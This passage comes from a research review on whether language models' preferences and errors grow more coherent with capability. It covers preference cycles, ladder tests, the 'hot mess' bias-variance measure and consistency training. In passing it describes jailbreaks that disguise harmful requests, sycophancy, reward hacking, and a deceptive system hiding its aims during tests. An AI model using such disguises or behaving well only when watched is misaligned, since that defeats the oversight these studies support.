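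Neither explanation predicted these preferences. An agent can be coherent whether it prefers tedious work or avoids it, and nothing obvious in a network's architecture favours one over the other. Wang and colleagues note that training often rewards models for doing tedious tasks. They had no versions of the models from before the later stages of training, so they couldn't tell which stage produced the preferences.

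The pressure explanation accounts better for the fall in cycles, but it again needs evidence that more capable models lost more by being inconsistent. Each choice in the experiment was separate, so a model's choices could form a cycle without creating any extra work for it. A defender of the design explanation could point out that many of the more capable models reason before they answer, which changes the system that makes the choice.

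### Changes in wording and order

All these results depend on the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, different phrasings and different option labels, and after long passages of software engineering text. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. But the test covered only two models from one developer, and two rankings of a varied list can correlate strongly while disagreeing about many outcomes of similar value. Wording does matter in some other settings, such as Andrews and Sarkar's stock forecasts, which became less coherent after an irrelevant remark about coffee.

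The order of the options affects more models. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B", whichever outcome had that label. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model answers this way when it is indifferent but has to pick a letter. Their evidence is that averaging the answers from both orders, which turns a constant "A" into an even split, made the fitted utilities more accurate across a wide range of models.

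Averaging over both orders would also help if the bias were hiding real preferences. Suppose a model's preference for an outcome raises the logit of its label by 1, but position bias raises the logit of "A" by 1.5. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it answers "A" in both orders, and averaging makes it look indifferent. If it samples at a temperature of 1, it picks the preferred outcome about 65% of the time across the two orders, so averaging reveals the preference. Buchanan and Foster's results suggest that position bias sometimes hides a real preference and sometimes decides choices where the model has little or none, because position decided some choices that traded return against risk as well as many between portfolios of about equal value.

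Wang and colleagues found even larger biases. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first of two work assignments by odds of 257 to 1. The average bias on these assignments corresponded to odds of about 11 to 1 for models that didn't reason first and less than 2 to 1 for models that could do so.

These biases affect the cycle rates, which the researchers calculated from the raw choices. They randomised which option came first, so a model that always picked the first one would in effect choose between the tasks at random. A quarter of its triads would then be cycles. When they excluded the most biased models, the correlation between cycles and capability weakened from −0.67 to −0.60 on the questions. On the work assignments it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance with 13 models. Much of the apparent trend on the work assignments may come from weak models that choose by position.

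Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because choices that form a cycle are incoherent whatever the cause. They are right if the outcomes being ranked are the tasks themselves. But the cause matters for explaining the trend, because a model could become more coherent by learning to ignore the position of the options, without changing how it ranks the tasks.

### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

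The seven-step ladders that Ajayi and colleagues built can show whether a model's values extend to slightly different outcomes, which a list of outcomes fixed in advance can't. For each ladder, Claude Opus 4.6 took a statement from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three worse and three better versions by changing the quality of one feature. For instance, the versions of a statement about a generator might range from a poor generator to an excellent one. The researchers dropped statements with no obvious scale, such as those about a religion gaining followers.

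Another model, GPT-5.5, then checked the 146 resulting ladders. The researchers kept a ladder only if GPT-5.5 put its seven steps in the intended order and preferred the higher step in at least 95% of direct comparisons. They also checked whether each step changed only the intended feature. This last check was inconclusive for 115 ladders, but they didn't reject a ladder for an inconclusive result. In total, 100 ladders passed.

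The researchers compared each step with each of the 30 rival statements 20 times, ten in each order, at a temperature of 0. Each ladder and rival gave a curve of seven win rates, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes if it never falls, as in this example:

0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90

If the fifth figure were 0.45, the curve would fail, because the model would have chosen the fifth step less often than the fourth. The table gives the percentage of curves that passed for each model that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning.

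| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning changed the scores of Nemotron and Opus much less than those of the GPT-5.4 models, and GLM-4.5 scored almost nine points lower with reasoning than without it. Capability doesn't predict the scores well either. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, passed on 60.0% of its curves without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 did with reasoning.

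The test is strict because a single answer out of 20 can make a curve fail. If a model found two neighbouring steps equally good and chose each over the rival at random half the time, the better step would get fewer wins than the worse one in about 44% of cases. Answers at a temperature of 0 vary much less than this, so noise probably explains only some of the failures. A fall from 0.55 to 0.45 creates a cycle in the model's majority choices if the model prefers the better step when it compares the two directly, but a fall from 0.90 to 0.85 doesn't, because the model still prefers both steps to the rival.

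The test is lenient in that a flat curve passes. A model that always picked the rival would have seven win rates of 0 and a perfect score. This may have helped Opus 4.6, whose curves were unusually flat. With reasoning on, it had the highest score in the study, but only 58.0% of its curves showed a statistically reliable upward trend, the lowest share of any model.

The secondary measures show that most models do respond to outcome quality. On average, 77.2% of curves had a reliable upward trend, and the best-fitting curve with no reversals accounted for 93% of the variation in win rates. Ajayi and colleagues also used the step and the rival to predict held-out choices. Given one trial where the model chose the ladder statement and one where it chose the rival, the predictions assigned the ladder statement a higher probability in the first trial about 92% of the time, compared with 66% when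 the researchers shuffled the steps. When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they preferred the better one 97.3% of the time, so they could usually rank the steps correctly even though their other choices did not follow that order.

The largest contrast is between two versions of GLM-4.5. For the base model, which had only the first stage of training, 10.1% of curves passed, compared with 79.5% for the finished model without reasoning. If the two share a network design, as is usual, later training accounts for most of the difference. That is evidence against the design explanation, but it doesn't show that the training worked by penalising inconsistency. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers read the base model's probabilities instead of its answers, and a base model may not treat the prompt as a question. They attribute its low score to a strong trend in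 the wrong direction, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that 87.4% of its curves passed a test they describe as detecting upward trends.

Scores also varied by subject. When models answered without reasoning, an average of 38% of curves about personal freedom passed, compared with 68% of curves about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text, which fits Chawla and colleagues' idea that models absorb several orderings from different authors. But there were only three ladders about personal freedom and four about life and species, so a few unusual statements could have produced this difference.

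The design explanation predicted that inconsistency would persist in larger models, and that models would do better when two steps were shown side by side than when the comparisons were in separate prompts. It doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini, which presumably have similar designs, score so differently. The pressure explanation is compatible with the failures, since a model can't detect a conflict between separate prompts and nothing suggests that training penalised such conflicts. But the same reasoning applies to the choices in *Utility Engineering*, where the largest models hardly ever produced a cycle.

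### Why the studies disagree about scale

| Study | Options | Main measures | Trend with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 500 varied outcomes | Cycles; accuracy of fitted utilities | Coherence rises |
| Wang and colleagues | Questions and work assignments of different types | Cycles in raw choices | Coherence rises, though less clearly for work assignments |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Seven versions of each statement | Reversals along a ladder | No steady rise |

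The most important difference is how close the options are in value. A model can reliably prefer a kayak to an asteroid strike and still be inconsistent about two kayaks of slightly different quality. Three random outcomes from a varied list will usually be far apart in value, so they seldom form a cycle. The seven steps of a ladder are much closer, and a reversal between any two neighbouring steps makes the curve fail.

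The measures can also disagree about the same choices, because a Thurstonian model can fit perfectly even when a ladder fails. Suppose the rival's utility has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The fourth step has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the fifth has an average of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2. The language model prefers the fifth step to the fourth 54% of the time. But it chooses the fourth over the rival 81% of the time and the fifth over the rival only 70% of the time, because the fifth's utility varies more. Ajayi and colleagues would count these choices as incoherent, but Mazeika and colleagues could fit them exactly with a Thurstonian model.

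Some of the ladder study's results do improve with scale. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Nano got every direct comparison right on 24 of the 100 ladders, Mini on 56 and the full GPT-5.4 on 70. With reasoning, the figures were 64, 79 and 85. A ladder with no wrong comparisons can't contain a cycle, so this count is close to what the other two studies measured, and it shows the same trend. These results call for some caution because GPT-5.5 helped select the ladders and may share the preferences of other OpenAI models.

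The choice of models also matters. Mazeika and colleagues included models as small as half a billion parameters, which may be too weak to answer consistently about anything. The ladder study's claim about scale relies mainly on three GPT-5.4 models, whose training may differ in ways that matter more than their size.

The studies suggest that more capable models rank options more coherently when the options differ a lot. They don't show that more capable models also make fine distinctions more consistently across separate prompts.

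### Whether preferred outcomes motivate a model

Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A preference like that would be dangerous if it guided the model's work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether such preferences affect how well models write.

They first fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were political policies and saving lives across different religions, nationalities and animal species. Judged by how well the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices, the preferences were very coherent. Mean accuracy was 0.944, and accuracy was at least 0.889 for every model and type of outcome.

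The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese, supposedly for a competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, the model wrote two entries, one for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models, which were not shown the outcomes, judged which entry was better.

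The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement. The results are therefore consistent with a very small effect, but not a large one.

Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether anything in the prompt could change the quality of the writing.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first version | 95% interval |
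|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urging the model to do its best against no such urging | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Telling the model it is "world-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Urging a model to do its best clearly improved its writing in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could write better than they normally did, and the judges could detect the difference. The harmful outcomes are the closest comparison, because there too only the promised consequence changed, and the writing got worse. But the researchers chose causes that training had probably taught all the models to oppose, so this effect may not come from a model's own ranking.

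The preferences could be real despite the null result. A model might not believe the sponsor is real, or it might care about doing its assigned work equally well whatever the prize, as a conscientious translator would. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, preferences determined which task a model did when the prompt offered a choice, so a preference could affect what a model picks without affecting how hard it tries.

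This result fits well with Goldstein's broader claim that token probabilities explain a language model's behaviour better than beliefs and desires do. A model can have stable probabilities for answering "A" or "B" without having any desire that carries over to essay writing. The result is harder to explain by pressure toward rationality. If these preferences have little effect on what a model does elsewhere, training would seldom have penalised inconsistency among them, yet they are among the most coherent measured so far. A defender of the pressure explanation could say that training made models consistent in general and that the consistency spread to these choices, but would then have to explain why it didn't spread to neighbouring steps on a ladder.

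## Whether errors become more random on harder tasks

The experiments on preferences compared a model's answers to different questions. A model can also be inconsistent by giving different answers to the same question when asked repeatedly. Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to fail mostly in this way.

The idea comes from *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a 2023 essay by the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. He observed that many fears about AI assume that a very intelligent system will also pursue one goal consistently. He doubted this because humans are intelligent and constantly undermine their own plans. To test his hunch, he recruited 14 scientists he knew. Some listed 60 living creatures, well-known people, organisations and machine learning models. Five then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, without knowing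 his hypothesis. In every category, entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

The survey is weak evidence because it measures opinions. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. Their instructions combined several ideas, including whether an entity seems to maximise one fixed utility function and whether it undermines itself. A company with many unrelated projects might fail the first test and pass the second. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot, and suggested that clever creatures may look incoherent only because people can't follow their reasons. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* described his arguments as reasonable but too weak to support his conclusions.

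He also noted that a less coherent system can still be more effective. If its capability rises tenfold while the share it applies coherently halves, its effective capability rises fivefold.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the raters with a measurement. The group, which includes Sohl-Dickstein, worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

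Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the spread of its individual answers around that average. Incoherence is variance's share of the error, with both added up over a set of questions:

Incoherence = total variance / total error

Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A. We can write each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, and define its error as the squared distance from the list for A. The error is then 0 for a right answer and 1² + 1² = 2 for a wrong one. The table shows three imaginary models.

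| Model | Answers over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | A 10%, B 90% | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |
| Medium | A 60%, B 20%, C 20% | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 70% |
| Large | A 95%, B 5% | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.095 | 95% |

From the small model to the large one, error falls from 1.80 to 0.10 while incoherence rises from 10% to 95%. The large model has less variance than the small one, but it has almost no bias, so variance makes up almost all of its remaining error. Hägele and colleagues mostly use a related measure that compares probabilities, and they report similar patterns with the measure used here.

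Incoherence in this sense has little to do with intransitive preferences. A model that chose A over B, B over C and C over A in every run would have no variance. The program described earlier that shuffles its options before each run would have a lot of variance but no cycles within a run. The measure also applies only to questions with a right answer, and a choice between a kayak and ten dollars doesn't have one.

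*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this measure departs from the ordinary meaning of "incoherence". Its example is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which is almost always right but has an incoherence above 99%. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything has an incoherence of zero. A commenter added that randomising is sometimes the best strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors, and the measure could count that variation as incoherence.

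One of the paper's authors agreed that the term "incoherence" had caused confusion, and suggested the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency". The ICLR 2026 conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence", while the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The same author listed two kinds of coherence that the experiments did not study: making few errors, and making errors that fit together within a single run. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the hastily written accompanying blog post but defended the measure. He accepted the point about the broken model. He thought the nearly perfect model would be reassuring, because any unwanted goal it pursued would change from one run to the next.

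### Longer reasoning and harder questions

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models, all from 2025 and since surpassed by newer models. They also trained their own small models.

| Test | What the model does | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answers multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge | The correct option |
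| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs faults in 500 software projects' tasks | Code that passes every unit test |
| Model-written evaluations | Answers questions about matters such as its own survival | The option labelled as safe |
| Imitating an optimiser | Moves step by step towards the lowest point of a surface | The lowest point |

For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers drew ten different sets of example questions and collected three answers with each set. They asked the commercial models to give every option a probability, so that the answers could reflect uncertainty instead of a forced guess.

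They then sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. Incoherence rose with reasoning length on GPQA and with the number of actions on the coding tasks. On GPQA it rose almost identically for every size of Qwen3, although the larger models got more questions right. On the coding tasks, o3-mini's incoherence started lowest and rose fastest.

The safety questions showed a similar pattern. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every run, though the researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable. They also removed the answer options from some questions and measured how much the written answers varied in meaning. This variation grew with reasoning length, with a few exceptions. The paper's detailed multiple-choice results leave out question sets with no noticeable trend, so readers can't tell from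 them how general the pattern is.

Models reason longer about hard questions, so difficulty could explain all of this. Harder tasks lead to more mistakes, which is why one commenter found the result trivial, but mistakes can become more common without becoming more random. A model with a misconception makes the same mistake every time, which counts as bias. On these benchmarks, bias and variance both grew on questions that took longer, and variance grew faster.

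To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question at the median reasoning length for that question. The longer runs were substantially more incoherent, though about as accurate. The same was true of coding runs with more actions.

A critic offered another explanation for this result. On many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one can reach any of them. The pattern would then come from the questions and would not be evidence about the models. A run may also become long because the model is already unsure.

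Changing the reasoning budget, a setting that controls how much a model reasons, is a better test of whether long reasoning causes incoherence. On GPQA, larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning itself made answers random, larger budgets should have increased incoherence. Long reasoning therefore looks more like a sign of uncertainty than a cause of it. This also fits the finding that reasoning makes some models' preferences more consistent.

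The researchers think larger budgets may help models backtrack and correct themselves. To check for this, they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "wait" while reasoning. The count had no clear relation to incoherence on GPQA, but on MMLU incoherence was higher when the model used the word more often.

No direct replication on newer models seems to have appeared by October 2026, but two later papers are relevant to the bias half of the measure. *Value Leakage* (2026) examines how models' own values shift their answers. In Claude Opus 4.7, longer reasoning was associated with less of this bias on eight of nine estimation questions, and most other models outside the Qwen family showed a similar pattern. The paper warns against concluding that the extra length prevents bias, because long and short reasoning often differ in other ways. But in two other tasks, setting a higher effort level did lower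 the bias. If bias falls and variance stays the same, incoherence rises even though the answers are no more random.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found no such benefit when it tested models for human cognitive biases. Across four model families and 30 test items, reasoning models were slightly more biased than matched models without reasoning, by 0.031 on the paper's scale. The true difference could be zero (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074).

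### Larger models

Model size had mixed effects on incoherence. In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. On easy MMLU questions, their remaining errors were also less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Results on GPQA were similar. Larger Gemma 3 models were less incoherent on four of five groups of MMLU questions, but slightly more incoherent on the hardest group. In the Llama 3 family, incoherence did not rise with size even on the hardest MMLU questions.

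Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the fall on easy questions. The calculation assumes the key has none. If the key were wrong on some questions, a model that always gave the true answer would be scored as making a consistent error. As models improve, such questions would make up more of the remaining error.

The clearest rise came from the models that Hägele and colleagues trained to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that looks for the lowest value of a function. The function was

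f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

where x is a position with four coordinates, b is the lowest point and A determines how steep the surface is in each direction. A conventional program produced 20,000 paths towards b, each with 4,096 short steps. The researchers trained transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict the next step, writing the numbers out as digits. Each model then made its own way from 4,096 new starting points for 2,048 steps. In the larger models bias was much lower, but variance had fallen far less. The paper concludes that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

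These models used greedy selection, so a given starting point always led to the same path. Variance here is the spread of end points from different starting points, whereas in the other tests it is the spread of answers to one question. Small models also tended to lose the correct path and get stuck, which kept their variance down. The critical essay argues that this sort of bias comes from a lack of ability and is not evidence of wrong goals. Sohl-Dickstein replied that he didn't understand the distinction. It matters here because the researchers trained every model to imitate the same optimiser, so a small model that gets stuck doesn't have a different goal.

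The essay also argues that the paper emphasizes its results selectively, since incoherence fell or stayed the same in most of the experiments on model size. Sohl-Dickstein answered that incoherence rises robustly with intelligence in two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison. But those two are his survey and the imitation task. Among real language models, the evidence leans toward incoherence falling, except on the hardest questions. The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues calls the relationship inconsistent and claims only that scale doesn't reliably make errors more coherent.

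### Averaging several attempts

Averaging reduced incoherence much more reliably than increasing model size did. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. As the theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same.

The medium model in the first table has a squared bias of 0.24 and a variance of 0.56. Averaging four of its answers reduces the variance to 0.14 and the error to 0.38, so incoherence falls from 70% to 37%. Averaging more answers can't reduce the error below the squared bias of 0.24.

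This method adds software around the model without changing the network or its training, so it is a change of architecture. It shows that design can remove random errors as well as produce them. But it only works when the system can start again, so an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't average that action with 31 others.

### Dynamical systems and optimisers

Hägele and colleagues did not test why incoherence rises, but they suggest a reason. A language model is a dynamical system, which means that its present state (the text so far) determines what it does next, apart from any randomness. An optimiser is a dynamical system whose steps keep bringing it closer to a goal. Most dynamical systems don't do this, so a language model has to be trained to act as an optimiser, just as it has to be trained to pursue what its developers intend. The researchers see no reason to expect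 that training a model to optimise is easier than training it to pursue the intended goals.

They add that random errors accumulate unless something corrects them. Suppose each step shifts an agent's position by a random amount with a variance of 0.01. After 100 steps, the variance of its position is 1. If the agent removed half of its accumulated deviation before each shift, the variance would level off at about 0.013.

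The paper supports the first part of this argument by claiming that optimisers of a fixed loss have "measure zero" among dynamical systems. Roughly, a system picked at random would have no chance of being one. The critical essay quotes a reply written by Claude Opus 4.5, which points out that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic. Language models do both because training doesn't pick systems at random. Sohl-Dickstein agreed with the reply and said this was his point, since developers have to work hard for almost every useful property.

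The essay's answer was that developers are working very hard on systems that can complete long tasks. Sohl-Dickstein responded that this work reduces total error but puts no meaningful pressure on how the remaining error divides into bias and variance.

The explanation starts with design, because a network that reads its own output has no built-in goal and can carry an early error forward. Goldstein argues that word prediction makes inconsistency unavoidable, but Hägele and colleagues don't claim that any amount of training would fail. Their imitation experiment suggests that enough training could work, since larger transformers followed the correct path for longer. Their argument is therefore mainly about insufficient training, though design determines how much correction the training has to supply.

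Greater randomness in errors on harder tasks is also compatible with pressure toward rationality, because a reward for right answers doesn't favour consistent mistakes. Suppose a model gives the right answer, A, in 40% of runs and B in the other 60%. Always answering B would make it perfectly consistent but reduce its accuracy to zero. Training removes variance where the model can learn to give the right answer every time. On questions it can't yet master, occasional right answers get more reward than a consistent wrong one, so errors could become rarer but stay random.

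People disagree about whether these results are evidence about more advanced systems. A defender of the paper argued that a system that is generally good at pursuing goals but has the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, and gave the example of a game-playing agent that learned to move right when it was supposed to collect a coin. Random failures would be some evidence that a system is not of this kind, though the defender called the evidence from these experiments extremely weak. The essay's author replied that a deceptive system could behave well throughout a test, so the measure would detect only its random errors. Sohl-Dickstein counts deliberate deception as bias, but an experiment can record that bias only if the system acts on its aim during the test.

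### Different causes behind one number

Another reader of the paper argued that incoherence combines at least three kinds of failure. In a long task, a model may lose track of information it received early. It may never look for information it needs, even when it could get it by asking one question. Or it may have all the information it needs and still choose badly, because training left its values poorly calibrated for that situation.

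To tell these causes apart, the reader proposed rerunning the failed runs with the important information repeated just before the decision. If the model then acted correctly, it had lost track of that information. For the remaining failures, the experimenter would prompt the model to ask for more information before acting. Any failures that remained after both changes would point to the model's values. The reader expected lost information to account for most of the incoherence, especially in long runs, but offered no results.

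Measuring bias and variance doesn't distinguish these causes either. A model that never checks whether a file is in use before deleting it will fail the same way each time, so its error is bias. If it checks in half of its runs, the same weakness appears as variance. The experiment would give more evidence about where the inconsistency comes from. If repeating the information fixed most failures, better memory in the surrounding software might be enough. Failures that remained after both changes would probably need further training.

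## What happens when consistency is trained

Interventions, such as rerunning a failed task with one thing changed, reveal more about causes than comparisons between finished models do. When Ajayi and colleagues compared the GPT-5.4 models, for example, they couldn't tell whether size or training explained the differences.

An experimenter can change either the design or the training while holding the other fixed. If retraining the same network removes a cycle, the design didn't make the cycle inevitable. This doesn't show that a lack of pressure caused the cycle, since a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. To show that pressure removed the cycle, the experiment also needs a control group that gets the same amount of training without the penalty for inconsistency.

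### Making inconsistency costly

Standard training scores each answer separately, so nothing in the score reflects a cycle. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures of language models come from this practice. They propose adding a function φ that scores several answers together, for example by giving 0 to consistent answers and −1 to inconsistent ones. Training would then maximise

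ordinary score + λ × E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)]

where the x's are related prompts, the y's are the model's answers, and λ sets how much consistency matters. To target cycles, φ could take a model's choices between each pair of three options and return −1 if they run in a circle.

The ordinary score has to stay in the formula because φ alone has useless solutions. For example, a model that ranked everything alphabetically would never produce a cycle. Pres and colleagues present no experiments of their own, but they show that many existing methods fit this formula.

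One such method is consistency training, which Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used on two problems in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user, and a jailbreak is text that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. In both cases, the model answers a plain prompt well but answers badly when the prompt contains something irrelevant. The researchers paired each plain prompt with a version that added irrelevant text, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"

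They tried two training signals. In output training, the model first answers the plain prompt, and then learns to give that same answer to the altered prompt. In activation training, the loss is the squared distance between the network's internal activity on the two prompts, averaged over layers and over the tokens at the end that both prompts share:

loss = average of ‖h(altered prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

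Here h is the network's activity during training and h₀ is its activity before training. A third group of models learned from answers that an older or weaker model had written. This group is close to the control needed to test the pressure explanation, because these models practised good answers without having to match their own answers.

The table shows results for two of the five models. The sycophancy column comes from different training runs than the two jailbreak columns.

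| Model and training | Avoids the user's wrong suggestion | Complies with harmful requests (ClearHarm) | Answers harmless requests that look harmful (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, no extra training | 62.1% | 88.8% | 98.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, output training | 74.0% | 33.7% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B, activation training | 73.3% | 72.4% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, another model's answers | 64.0% | 3.9% | 81.9% |
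| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no extra training | 86.0% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, output training | 89.2% | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, activation training | 86.7% | 52.2% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, another model's answers | 81.4% | 11.2% | 87.5% |

The network's layout and output rule stayed the same, so the design did not make these inconsistencies inevitable. The sycophancy results also suggest that matching the model's own answers helped, since matching another model's answers did little for Gemma 3 4B and made Gemini worse. But those other answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, so their quality may explain the difference.

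In the jailbreak tests on Gemma, however, copying an older model's refusals reduced harmful answers far more than consistency training did, so a large gain in consistency can come from plain imitation. Output training made Gemini refuse many harmless requests. The researchers chose among training runs using a score that balanced safety against helpfulness, and some of the runs they rejected changed both less.

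Consistency training also depends on the model already behaving well. If the model answered a harmful request when asked plainly, output training would teach it to answer the disguised version too. Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only the harmful requests that the model refused when they were stated plainly but answered when they were disguised. The pressure toward consistency made the model's answers agree on refusal because the researchers had selected these examples.

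### Whether consistency spreads

General pressure toward coherence should also improve kinds of consistency that the training didn't target. In Irpan and colleagues' experiment, the gains did extend to new questions. They trained against sycophancy on three sets of questions and tested on a fourth, and their jailbreak tests included some disguises the models hadn't seen. But they trained separate models for sycophancy and jailbreaks, so the experiment can't show whether reducing one problem also reduces the other.

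Training a model to be consistent in its outputs does not necessarily make its internal activity consistent, or the reverse, even on the same problem. When Gemma 3 4B was trained to give matching outputs on paired prompts, its internal activity on those prompts grew further apart. When it was trained to match its internal activity instead, the loss used for output training barely fell. Both methods reduced sycophancy by about the same amount, apparently in different ways.

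Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested more problems and found that training against one failure sometimes made a model more robust to another. But the effect depends on the method. *Two more methods for consistency training*, a post about the same project, reports that output training worked well against attacks that insert text as if the model had written it, while methods that act on internal activity either stopped working or also suppressed harmless behaviour.

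Consistency training can also make sycophancy worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven training methods to 108 models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking (earning reward in ways the developers didn't intend) and emergent misalignment (general bad behaviour that results from narrow training on bad behaviour), but they increased sycophancy. This result fits Irpan and colleagues' warning about starting behaviour, because consistency training can reinforce flattery in a model that already flatters its users.

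Another form of consistency is agreement between repeated answers to the same question. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025) sampled several answers to each problem and trained the model to prefer the most common answer over the least common. They report large improvements in reasoning. The method works when a model's right answers agree more often than its wrong ones. If 40% of a model's answers to a problem are right and the other 60% share the same mistake, the training would reinforce the mistake.

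None of these experiments measured preferences between outcomes. The closest evidence is Buchanan and Foster's fine-tuning on portfolios, which reduced position bias more reliably than it reduced cycles. Pres and colleagues hope that consistency training will generalise as instruction training did, when models learned to follow kinds of instructions they hadn't practised. So far, trained models reliably improve on new examples of the same problem but only sometimes on other problems. This is less generalisation than would be expected from a general pressure toward rationality, but most of the experiments penalised only one narrow kind of inconsistency. A model trained against ten kinds at once might find it easier to become consistent in general than to learn ten separate corrections.

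### Correcting forecasts without retraining

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) held the training fixed and changed the software around the model. They measured inconsistency by treating the model's probabilities as prices in a betting market and calculating the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by correcting them. For example, a trader could guarantee a profit if the model gave an event a probability of 0.5 and gave 0.6 to the event not happening, because the two should add up to 1.

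In their market, a trader who moves the probability of a statement from p₀ to p earns ln(p/p₀) dollars if the statement turns out true and ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) if it turns out false. The trader's best move here is to change 0.5 to about 0.45 and 0.6 to about 0.55. If the event happens, the trader earns

ln(0.45/0.5) + ln(0.45/0.4) ≈ 0.01

and the profit is about the same if it doesn't. Unrounded prices make the two profits exactly equal. In general, for probabilities a and b, the guaranteed profit is

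V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The formula gives zero when a and b add up to 1. It gives a higher value to the same error when a probability is near 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of 1 by 0.1, as do 0.5 and 0.6, but the first pair gives the trader nearly six times the profit.

Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks like this to models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, all now old. They counted a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. On questions from forecasting websites, o1-mini failed the check described earlier 58% of the time.

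More consistent forecasters were usually more accurate. The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, so lower scores are better. Across all ten checks, average guaranteed profit had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions written from news articles. The check that best predicted accuracy tested conditional probability. If a model gives A a probability of 0.5, and gives B a probability of 0.6 if A happens, it should give 0.3 to both happening. Guaranteed profit on this check had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 with the Brier score. The correlations for the check on an event and its negation were 0.60 and −0.36, so that check did not predict accuracy on the news questions.

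These correlations could arise because better models are better at everything. The researchers acknowledge this, and they tested only a limited selection of forecasters. To isolate the effect of consistency, they built a program that asks GPT-4o mini a question and a logically related one, calculates the trader's corrected probabilities, and returns the corrected answer to the first question.

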